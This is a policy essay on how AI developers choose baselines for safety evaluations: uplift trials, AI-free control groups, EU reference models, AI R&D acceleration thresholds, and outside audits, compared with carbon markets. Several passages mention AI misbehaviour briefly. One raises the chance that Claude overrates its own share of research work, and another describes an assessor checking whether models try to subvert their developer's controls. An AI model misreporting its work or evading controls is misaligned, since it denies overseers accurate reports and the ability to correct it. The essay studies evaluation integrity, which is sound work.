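A drug company has to show that its drug works, so a trial with too few patients usually hurts the company. But if an AI developer treats the absence of significant uplift in a safety test as permission to release a model, a smaller trial makes release more likely.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 percent for new claims about cause and effect. This guards against false alarms but makes real uplift harder to detect. In the earlier example of 20 percent against 40, each group would need about 130 people instead of about 80. The paper also recommends reporting the effect size with a confidence interval, which matters more here because a developer could then call a model safe only if the whole interval lay below its threshold. With too few participants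 the interval would be wide, so the developer would have a reason to recruit more.

Developers rarely have time for a large trial. A senior author on the Hong study writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. He suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. This schedule assumes that a developer can strengthen its safeguards later, which is impossible once anyone can download the model.

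He also considers the control group's result valuable in itself, because experts had disagreed about what novices could do without AI. In a survey, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group would complete the core tasks, almost twice the actual share. On the task where AI seemed to help most, the internet group did much better than the researchers had expected. A developer who estimated the baseline instead of measuring it could have set it far too high or far too low.

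### Search engines that include AI

Until recently, researchers could create an AI-free control group by giving people a search engine. Search engines now answer many questions with AI-written summaries, and some of the pages they find are written with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic has described its control condition as "2023 level online resources". But participants in a 2025 trial use the 2025 internet, so researchers may have to block certain sites or search engines to recreate the older one.

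Hong and colleagues did this with specially configured laptops and phones. They blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the devices and the network, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group said afterwards that they had occasionally used AI. Excluding these four from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

More widespread cheating would make a model look safer. In the first example, 20 percent of people succeeded without AI and 40 percent with it. If 30 percent of the control group secretly used the model and did as well as the people given it, the control group's success rate would be 26 percent, and the ratio would fall from 2.0 to about 1.5. The people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested separating the groups, monitoring their devices, and offering an amnesty at the end so that participants could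 admit to cheating without losing their pay.

Even a well-enforced AI-free control becomes less realistic each year, because few attackers would avoid AI. Anthropic argues that the right comparison is with the "most easily accessible alternative", which in 2025 it took to be the internet. If free chatbots become just as accessible, they would belong in the control group by the same principle. Measured uplift would then fall even if the new model was no safer. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this form of risk creep the "boiling frog" problem.

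Running two control groups, one without AI and one with the best existing model, would measure both the total change and the part due to the new release. METR's post suggests that this need not cost much more, since most of the expense is fixed and another model is easy to add once a trial has participants. But dividing 153 people into three groups instead of two would leave only 51 in each, and the comparison with the existing model needs the most people.

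### Human baselines and reporting standards

Developers also test models without human users and compare the scores with those of people. For a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, Anthropic set its threshold at the experts' average score of 22.1 percent, which even Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed. This was a demanding baseline because the experts had answered questions in their own specialities. Another biology test had no human baseline yet, only its makers' guess that experts would score about 10 percent.

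A company trying to show that its model is safe benefits from a strong human baseline, because the model takes longer to reach it, but the same company would prefer a weak baseline when advertising the model. McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers sometimes describe a model as "above human average" without saying clearly how expert the humans were.

The STREAM reporting standard has 28 criteria for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Under it, developers who use human baselines should describe who the participants were, how they were recruited, how well they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers should also report how much time participants had, which tools they could use, and whether they had any incentive to try hard. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and give another point of comparison.

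STREAM does not cover uplift trials, but McCaslin and colleagues offer some preliminary advice on them. They recommend disclosing where participants came from, their background and experience with AI, the models and safeguards used, and any steps taken to stop the control group from using AI. *Principles and Guidelines*, published in May 2026, fills part of the gap with 33 guidelines for randomised trials. It notes that many capability thresholds refer to increasing human abilities without specifying whether the humans in the comparison already have AI. A developer with such a threshold can choose its baseline after seeing the model's results.

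These standards would make a convenient control group easier to spot, but they don't require any particular one. Some people interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted to agree on standard control groups for common kinds of trial. STREAM's most useful protection against convenient choices is its advice on thresholds. To meet the relevant criterion in full, a developer must state whether it committed in advance, publicly or to a credible third party such as a government AI institute, to which results would change its conclusion. Such an institute could also check details that are too dangerous to publish.

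Even basic information about a trial can be missing. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said system cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. Secrecy also limits what is known about AI companies' own trials. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people for interviews, and only one of the 16 who agreed worked at an AI company.

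Developers are also moving on to questions that are harder to test with a control group. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, a threshold that concerns well-funded teams rather than novices. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for this finding, notes that it depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. METR's post explains that a trial with experts would be difficult because teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

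## A developer's own past as the baseline

A developer can avoid recruiting a control group by comparing its new model with one it has already released. It knows its own earlier models better than it knows other developers' models, and if people have used one for months without a disaster, a similar model is probably not much more dangerous. In the European Union, a developer that can show this similarity may skip some outside checks. Anthropic and OpenAI also compare today's pace of progress with a past pace they treat as normal to decide whether AI has begun to speed up AI research.

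### Safe reference models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their models' risks to society. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this requirement currently covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Under its safety chapter, they must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and humans losing control of a model. For each risk, a developer can argue that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*.

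A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have judged the model's risks acceptable, and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, must have received a report on it. Either way, the developer must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

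The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models to use them as the reference. To use another company's model, a developer would need everything required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Companies that sell access to their models normally keep the parameters secret, so the reference will usually be one of the developer's own models. The competitor clauses in safety frameworks refer instead to a rival's model.

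The new model must then closely resemble the reference. The developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause the harm in question. The new model must not score higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks), beyond a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not know of any difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. A model with the same abilities as the reference but much weaker safeguards would not qualify.

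Developers have to leave a safety margin for measurement error and for anything they don't know about the reference. The Code requires this margin to be "sufficiently wide" but gives no figure. The margin matters a lot when the benchmark is small. Suppose two models each answer half of 200 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between them runs from about −10 to +10 percentage points, so a tie doesn't show that the new model is no better. With 5,000 questions, the interval shrinks to 2 points either way. Adding questions doesn't help if both models score close to 100 percent, because there is then little room to measure an improvement.

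### What the developer gains

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outside evaluation | Required, unless the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluator | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
| New report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
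| Published summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| Published summary of the safety framework | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required if all the developer's models qualify |

The exemption from outside evaluation is probably worth the most to a developer. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so an exempt developer could save about four weeks just before a release.

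The developer still has to assess the model's risks itself and judge them acceptable. It must explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions, so the regulator can dispute a weak comparison. Outsiders have less chance to do so because the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of that report.

A separate exemption does depend on other companies. Developers don't have to follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if a more capable model is available for anyone to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. But this baseline also rises whenever a company releases a more capable model for download.

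### Old references and small increases

Some reference models may never have gone through the Code's assessment, because they were already on the market. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who chaired the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then available in the EU. All three could qualify as reference models, and their developers had tested them under their own policies. The lack of assessment matters more for a model that its developer barely tested. To use a model as a reference, the developer must have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable, and it may meet that condition simply because it hasn't looked for such grounds.

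This route becomes less useful to the leading developers over time, because no new models can join the group and these developers' latest models are too capable to match the scores of models from mid-2025. A developer further behind could use it for longer if it had a suitable model of its own on the market before the Code came out.

Developers can also disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk. Otherwise, a model could lose the exemption because of a trivial improvement on one of 20 benchmarks. But a small improvement in a score can make a large difference to what a model can do. For example, if an attack takes ten steps and a model must get every one right, raising its reliability per step from 90 to 93 percent raises its chance of success from 35 to 48 percent. Because the Code's condition concerns risk, the developer should examine the whole attack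 and not only the change in reliability per step. However, the developer makes the first judgement about what counts as minor.

### How far a chain of comparisons can drift

Risk creep could occur here too if each model became the reference for the next. For example, a hypothetical developer might consider each 2-point increase on a benchmark minor.

| Model | Score | Increase over previous model | Increase over model A |
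|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | | |
| B | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 56 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 58 | 2 | 8 |

The Code limits this drift by requiring later reference models to have completed the full assessment, so Model B can't become the reference for C just because it resembled A. The developer must also have judged B's risks acceptable using measurable capability tiers, including at least one that B has not reached. If the next tier begins at 55 points, D enters it even if it barely differs from C, and the developer must apply the safeguards planned for that tier. The limit therefore depends on absolute capability, although the developer defines the tiers in its own framework and can revise them.

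The protection is less certain for outside evaluation. If B skipped it because B resembled A, the Code is unclear on whether B has "completed" the full assessment. When a model loses its reference, the Code describes the steps it was exempted from as parts of the assessment still to be completed, which suggests that B has not. On this reading, the developer must either compare C with A, which would show the accumulated increase, or have outsiders evaluate B first. But a developer could argue that B completed every step that applied to it. On that view, if A was on the market before July 2025, all five models could be sold without any outside evaluation under the Code. The stricter reading seems better because, under its own terms, the Code should be interpreted with a focus on assessing and reducing risk.

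A reference can also lose its status, for example if a serious incident shows that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for the models that relied on it, or to complete everything it skipped for them. A developer could replace a model before that deadline. Anthropic, for example, published system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Sonnet 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September. Even within the six months, if the developer can no longer consider the risks of a model that relied on the old reference acceptable, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing that model.

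Anthropic makes similar comparisons under its own policies. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports the same conclusion about that model. It also rates Sonnet 5's alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 therefore looked unremarkable compared with the company's strongest models, but riskier than its direct predecessors.

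When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it judged the model's research abilities to be similar to those of Mythos 5 and decided that Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thought this reasonable in his article *Claude Opus 5*, as long as someone had confirmed that the model's lower price and higher speed didn't change the answer. A cheaper model lets more people, or more copies of the model, do the same dangerous work, which benchmarks would not normally show. Mowshowitz objected more strongly to the fact that Anthropic's autonomy tests no longer distinguished between its best models.

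### The normal pace of AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner and developers have less time to prepare for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both have capability thresholds for this, which depend on a ratio:

acceleration = current pace ÷ normal pace

The baseline is the developer's normal pace of progress. A higher baseline makes the acceleration look smaller, so a developer that wants to stay below the threshold benefits from overstating how fast it used to progress.

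OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses 2024 as the baseline year. A model reaches the "high" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One test for the "critical" level is whether AI can produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

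Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set a lower multiple and an earlier baseline. AI would cross the threshold if it caused two years' worth of progress in one year, judged by the average pace between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic measured progress by effective training compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 instead refers to a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". The multiple is the same, but the pace of development is broader than training compute and leaves more room for judgement about how to measure it.

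The choice of baseline years matters because progress was already speeding up. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks, began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. If scores rose by 10 points a year before that date, 19 points a year after it, and 30 points a year now, the current pace would be three times the older one but only about 1.6 times the newer one. It would therefore exceed a threshold of double the baseline pace only if the baseline came from the older period.

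### A baseline that moves every year

A developer could also compare each year's pace of research with the previous year's. Suppose AI makes research 1.5 times as fast every year, and the developer's threshold is a doubling.

| Year | Pace | Compared with previous year | Compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.5 times | 1.50 times |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
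| 3 | 3.38 | 1.5 times | 3.38 times |

The developer crosses the threshold in year 2 with the fixed baseline but never crosses it with the rolling baseline, although after three years its research is about 3.4 times as fast as at the start. If research became 1.9 times as fast each year, the developer would still stay below the threshold with the rolling baseline, and after three years its research would be almost seven times as fast.

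Averaging over a longer period reduces the problem. The average pace in years 0 to 2 is 1.58, and the pace in year 3 is 2.1 times that. But the developer would still cross the threshold a year later than with the fixed baseline. A rolling research baseline becomes more lenient after a fast year, unlike forest reference levels with periodic resets, which become harder to beat after a country reduces its clearing.

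OpenAI's 2024 baseline stays fixed unless the company chooses another year when it revises its framework. The drawback of a fixed year is that research may speed up for reasons other than AI, such as more staff or computing power. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Neither change requires AI to do the research. Anthropic deals with this by counting only acceleration that it can attribute to AI, so it has to estimate AI's contribution.

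### When the pace changed, and why

Anthropic has used its own version of Epoch's index to look for a change in the pace of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a commentary on Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much the result depends on where the old trend ends.

| Last model before the change | Earlier growth (points a year) | Later growth (points a year) | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
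| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The earlier pace is almost identical in both rows, so the difference comes from the later period. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the score rose by about 8 points in that time, according to the commentary's estimate from the graph. A single strong model can make the trend look very steep over such a short period. The figure of 1.86 is therefore more reliable, but it is just below a doubling, and a developer that chose the break after seeing both results could choose the side of the threshold it preferred.

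Even a correct estimate of the pace doesn't show how much AI contributed. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive, but that AI would have to make them roughly forty times as productive to double overall progress, since research also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this figure. Its author guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and expects a fortyfold increase to much more than double it.

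A measured fourfold speedup would have put Anthropic's staff about a tenth of the way to the threshold on Anthropic's estimate, but almost at it on Redwood's. Redwood's author doubts that staff were really working four times as fast, so he doesn't conclude that they had almost reached the threshold. Both conversions are estimates, so a developer could keep a model below the threshold by choosing a pessimistic one, even with an accurate survey and a fixed baseline year.

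### Who measures the pace

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies. Much of that evidence has come from the companies' own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which addressed the related question of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy by then, so the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

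Anthropic published a more systematic measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as being able to complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It had not reached AL5 on any of the work Anthropic measured.

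Claude also produced the ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One instance of Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each task, and another assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. If Claude consistently overrates itself, 26 percent is too high, but the increase since February could still be real. If Anthropic later switches to a newer Claude that rates differently, part of any change in the figure could come from the switch.

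The index also measures AI's share of the work rather than the pace of research. Suppose every task takes equally long and researchers do them one after another. If AI finished 26 percent of them instantly and didn't help with the rest, the work would take 74 percent as long, so research would go 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to double, AI would have to finish half the tasks instantly. In practice, Claude doesn't work instantly, but it helps with most of the other tasks, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. The index is therefore better for showing a trend than for deciding whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

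The system card for Opus 5.5 appeared five days after the index. Anthropic wrote that the model was far from replacing its researchers, that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. That testing offered limited support. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days, half of what the EU Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, and used five tasks. It did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR received no payment, and it approved the final text after Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it.

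METR gained much deeper access for a report it released in November. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that much of the acceleration came from AI itself.

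It is unclear whether Anthropic crossed its threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated recent progress to be about 1.3 to 3 times as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on the report and Anthropic's policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But the range includes values well below a doubling, and METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 60 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its earlier level. An older baseline would make the acceleration look larger, because almost all of METR's comparison period came after the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024.

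The choice of models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz describes one calculation that rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when it included recent models Anthropic used internally. A company that reported only on its public models could therefore make its current pace look slower than it was.

METR warned that its figure might be too high, because it covered well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest acceleration look larger. That would make it harder for a company to stay below a safety threshold, but it could help one impress investors. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, but they don't report any evidence that it distorted its records for either purpose.

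Outsiders can check only part of the work, because Anthropic removed much of the detail from the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too. He accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to verify, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy.

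## Which incentives and safeguards carry over to AI developers

Carbon registries and electricity regulators had to check companies that controlled much of the evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, and some of their safeguards would work well for AI. Others are designed for cases where a company gains a little more from every unit it adds to its baseline, or where someone can correct mistakes later. Neither condition holds for the decision to release a model.

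### A pass mark instead of a price per tonne

A carbon scheme pays for every tonne, so a forest developer gains from each hectare it adds to its baseline, however much it has already exaggerated. An AI developer facing a capability threshold gains from raising its baseline only if doing so moves the result across the threshold.

Suppose a developer must add safeguards costing $50 million if people using its model succeed at a dangerous task at least 1.5 times as often as the control group. In a fair trial, 20 percent of the control group would succeed.

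| Success with the model | Ratio in a fair trial | Control-group success needed to avoid the safeguards | Gain from inflating the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.2 | Already low enough | None |
| 32% | 1.6 | Just over 21.3% | $50 million |
| 60% | 3.0 | Just over 40% | $50 million |

In the second row, the developer might only have to give the control group an extra afternoon or a slightly better search tool, and outsiders would struggle to call that manipulation. In the third row, it would have to double the control group's success rate, which is much harder to explain. The temptation to manipulate the baseline is therefore strongest just above the threshold, so an auditor with little time should start with the models that only just passed.

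Chance matters most near the threshold. If a model's true ratio is exactly 1.5, an unbiased trial will fall below 1.5 about half the time. A developer that ran three independent trials and reported only the lowest result would avoid the safeguards about 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³), even if every control group was fair. This is like a forest developer calculating baselines under several methodologies and submitting the highest.

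### What outsiders can observe

An AI developer that guesses the baseline for a misuse trial has less excuse than a forest developer, because it could have measured a control group. No one can observe what would have happened to a forest without the carbon project.

But harm is harder to observe in AI evaluations than in forests. Cleared forest is the harm that carbon credits are meant to prevent, while a good score on a written attack plan is only a proxy for an attack. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside a test's specific settings. A developer could measure the control group perfectly and still not know how much the model would help a real attacker.

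Control groups also can't supply every baseline. A company can time its staff on the same task with and without AI, but it can't rerun a whole year of research without AI to find out how fast it would have gone. It also can't easily run a trial on a competitor's unreleased model. For these comparisons, AI developers depend on estimates, much as forest carbon developers do.

Customers are unlikely to demand a better baseline. A business that pays for access to a model wants it to be capable and to refuse few requests, and the victims of an attack take no part in the sale. The carbon market is similar, in that neither buyer nor seller needs an accurate counterfactual. One difference is that a disaster could ruin the AI developer too.

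### The advantage of appearing capable

AI developers also have reason to make their models look better than their competitors'. A company may advertise that its model solves twice as many hacking tasks as a competitor's, then write in its safety report that the competitor's model already gives attackers almost the same help. Both statements could be true if they concern different tasks. If they concern the same tasks, they appear to conflict, and an evaluator who reads both documents can ask the company to explain. Forest developers have no comparable reason to advertise that their forest was never under threat.

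Companies can also attract recruits by being cautious. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This gives a developer a reason to adopt safeguards that no law requires. But job candidates can see whether a company has promised outside evaluations much more easily than whether it chose a fair control group, so the effect is probably weakest for technical choices like a baseline.

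Voluntary checks can also suffer from adverse selection. A developer has more reason to let outside evaluators in if it expects a good report. The developers that let them in may therefore be safer than those that don't, and their results are weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

### Motive and opportunity, but no proven case

AI developers have a motive and an opportunity to inflate their baselines, but their published trials, system cards and safety frameworks do not show that any of them chose a baseline to pass an evaluation. Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 is some evidence against such manipulation, because the company applied stronger safeguards even though the measured uplift was below its own limit.

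In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google if they decided to. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's AI safety law while keeping its own policy. In his view, this shows that a company will write one document for the law and another that it takes seriously. Neither point is evidence that a company manipulated a baseline.

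The lack of a proven case of manipulation by AI developers is only weakly reassuring, because outsiders would have trouble finding one. Researchers could compare dozens of forest projects and notice that the errors nearly all favoured the project developers. At the refrigerant plants, they could see that production matched the limit year after year. The AI equivalent would be a cluster of results just below the thresholds, but a few companies releasing a few models a year produce too few results to distinguish a cluster from chance.

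In the paper mill cases, investigators could demand emails and sworn testimony. A developer that ran three control groups and reported only one would leave a similar record in its files, but this safeguard carries over only if someone outside the company can inspect them.

### Eight safeguards and their AI counterparts

The table lists the main safeguards from carbon and electricity markets with their nearest equivalents for AI.

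| Safeguard | Counterpart for AI | Position in December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else sets the baseline | A regulator or auditor chooses the control group or comparison model | Developers choose in their own frameworks; the EU Code sets conditions for a reference model, but the developer picks it | An independent baseline can still be wrong or out of date |
| Fewer permitted methods | Standard control groups and tests | Voluntary guidelines on reporting and trial design | Developers may train or adjust models to do well on a known test |
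| Fixed reference date | The tools or research pace of a named year | Anthropic uses 2023 models for one weapons threshold; OpenAI uses its 2024 pace of research | The company can change the date when it revises its framework |
| Conservative margins | Treating a result near a threshold as if it had crossed | Anthropic did this for Opus 4; the EU Code requires a margin but gives no figure | The developer decides how wide the margin is |
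| Measured controls | Uplift trials | A few, mostly small | Large trials take longer than developers wait before a release |
| Publication before testing | A registered plan that names the baseline and the pass mark | Used in some research trials; recommended for developers | A developer could register a plan and leave other trials unregistered |
| Auditors not chosen by the audited | A public body assigns the auditor | Anthropic and OpenAI choose their embedded evaluators | The auditor still needs access that the company controls |
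| Penalties | Fines, lawsuits or an order to withhold a model | California has sued OpenAI, but over incidents rather than baselines | Money can't reverse a catastrophe |

Several of these safeguards exist for AI only as promises or advice. The ones developers have adopted are reference dates, margins and trials, and developers control the details of all three.

### Fixing the comparison in advance

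Having someone other than the developer choose the baseline would remove the most direct conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors define the measures and criteria for an evaluation instead of only checking the ones a company has selected. An auditor with that power could ask for a second control group, or reject a comparison with a competitor's model whose safeguards nobody had tested.

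Having an independent party set the baseline would not guarantee its accuracy. Verra's independent contractors still used a ten-year average that was out of date by the time it applied. If a government decided today that every control group must use internet search without AI, evaluators in 2030 could apply the rule without bias and still learn little about what attackers could do by then. The rule would need regular updates, and developers would lobby over each one.

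A single assessor can at least apply the same method to several companies, as METR did on a small scale for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about their pace of progress. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically instead of following each release, so a developer can't time the comparison by choosing a launch date. But the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

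Permitting fewer methods gives developers less room to pick a favourable one. Suppose a developer can choose from five acceptable control groups, whose success rates range from 15 to 35 percent and average 25. If 45 percent of people succeed with the model, the ratio is 1.8 against the average rate but only about 1.3 against the 35 percent group, which is the most favourable to the developer. Prescribing one control group would remove this choice, but developers would then know exactly which test to prepare for. Brundage and colleagues try to avoid both problems by standardising the process, letting auditors choose the specific methods, and protecting the criteria against gaming.

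A reference date works only if it stays fixed, and developers often revise their frameworks. A company that changes the date could report results under both the old and new baselines for a while, so that readers can see whether a model passed because it was safer or because the baseline had changed.

A margin moves the pressure at the threshold to a lower level of risk but doesn't remove it. If the developer in the earlier example had to add safeguards at a ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.5, it would be tempted to adjust a result of 1.35. A small manipulation would then let through a less dangerous model than before. This is an improvement, but developers whose harmless models score 1.4 would also have to add safeguards.

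Ziosi and colleagues describe planning as the step that determines how a developer measures success and how much risk it will accept. An auditor who arrives after the tests may therefore be too late to question the choices that mattered most. Publishing the plan before the tests would solve this problem, provided the developer also registered every trial. Otherwise it could register three plans, each with a different control group, and publish only the trial whose result it preferred.

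OpenAI already accepts part of this. It says developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. That delay is reasonable if assessors have found a security hole. But if they find that a model gives too much uplift, the developer should fix it with a stronger safeguard that the assessors can retest, not with a new control group.

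### What a full audit would involve

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, roughly as accountants verify a company's finances. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including its records and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

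They recommend level 1, the best current practice, as a starting point for all advanced developers, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at level 1 could probably confirm that a developer had calculated its uplift ratio correctly. To find out whether the developer had discarded two other control groups, the auditor would need the internal records that become available at level 2. Even then, the auditor might miss a trial that the company had hidden.

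The paper also proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions stop being true. This would especially suit findings based on comparisons with other models. Suppose an auditor accepts that a new model adds little risk because another company already offers an equally capable model without safeguards. If that company then withdraws its model or adds strong safeguards, the finding should expire, and the new model's developer would have to justify its own safeguards again.

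To prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers in either direction. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Finally, they propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from bad audit firms, modeled on the PCAOB, the American body that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

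Accreditation alone isn't enough, since accredited auditors of forest carbon projects approved inflated baselines that followed the rules. An AI auditor who only checked that a company had followed its own framework could make the same mistake.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord in which leading developers agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and, as Reuters notes, does not specify how the reviews should be done.

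Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. These ties don't show that Accenture will be lenient, but a forest auditor with similar ties would attract the same suspicion. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, and acknowledged that nobody had yet settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

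OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) describes most of their tasks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
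| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
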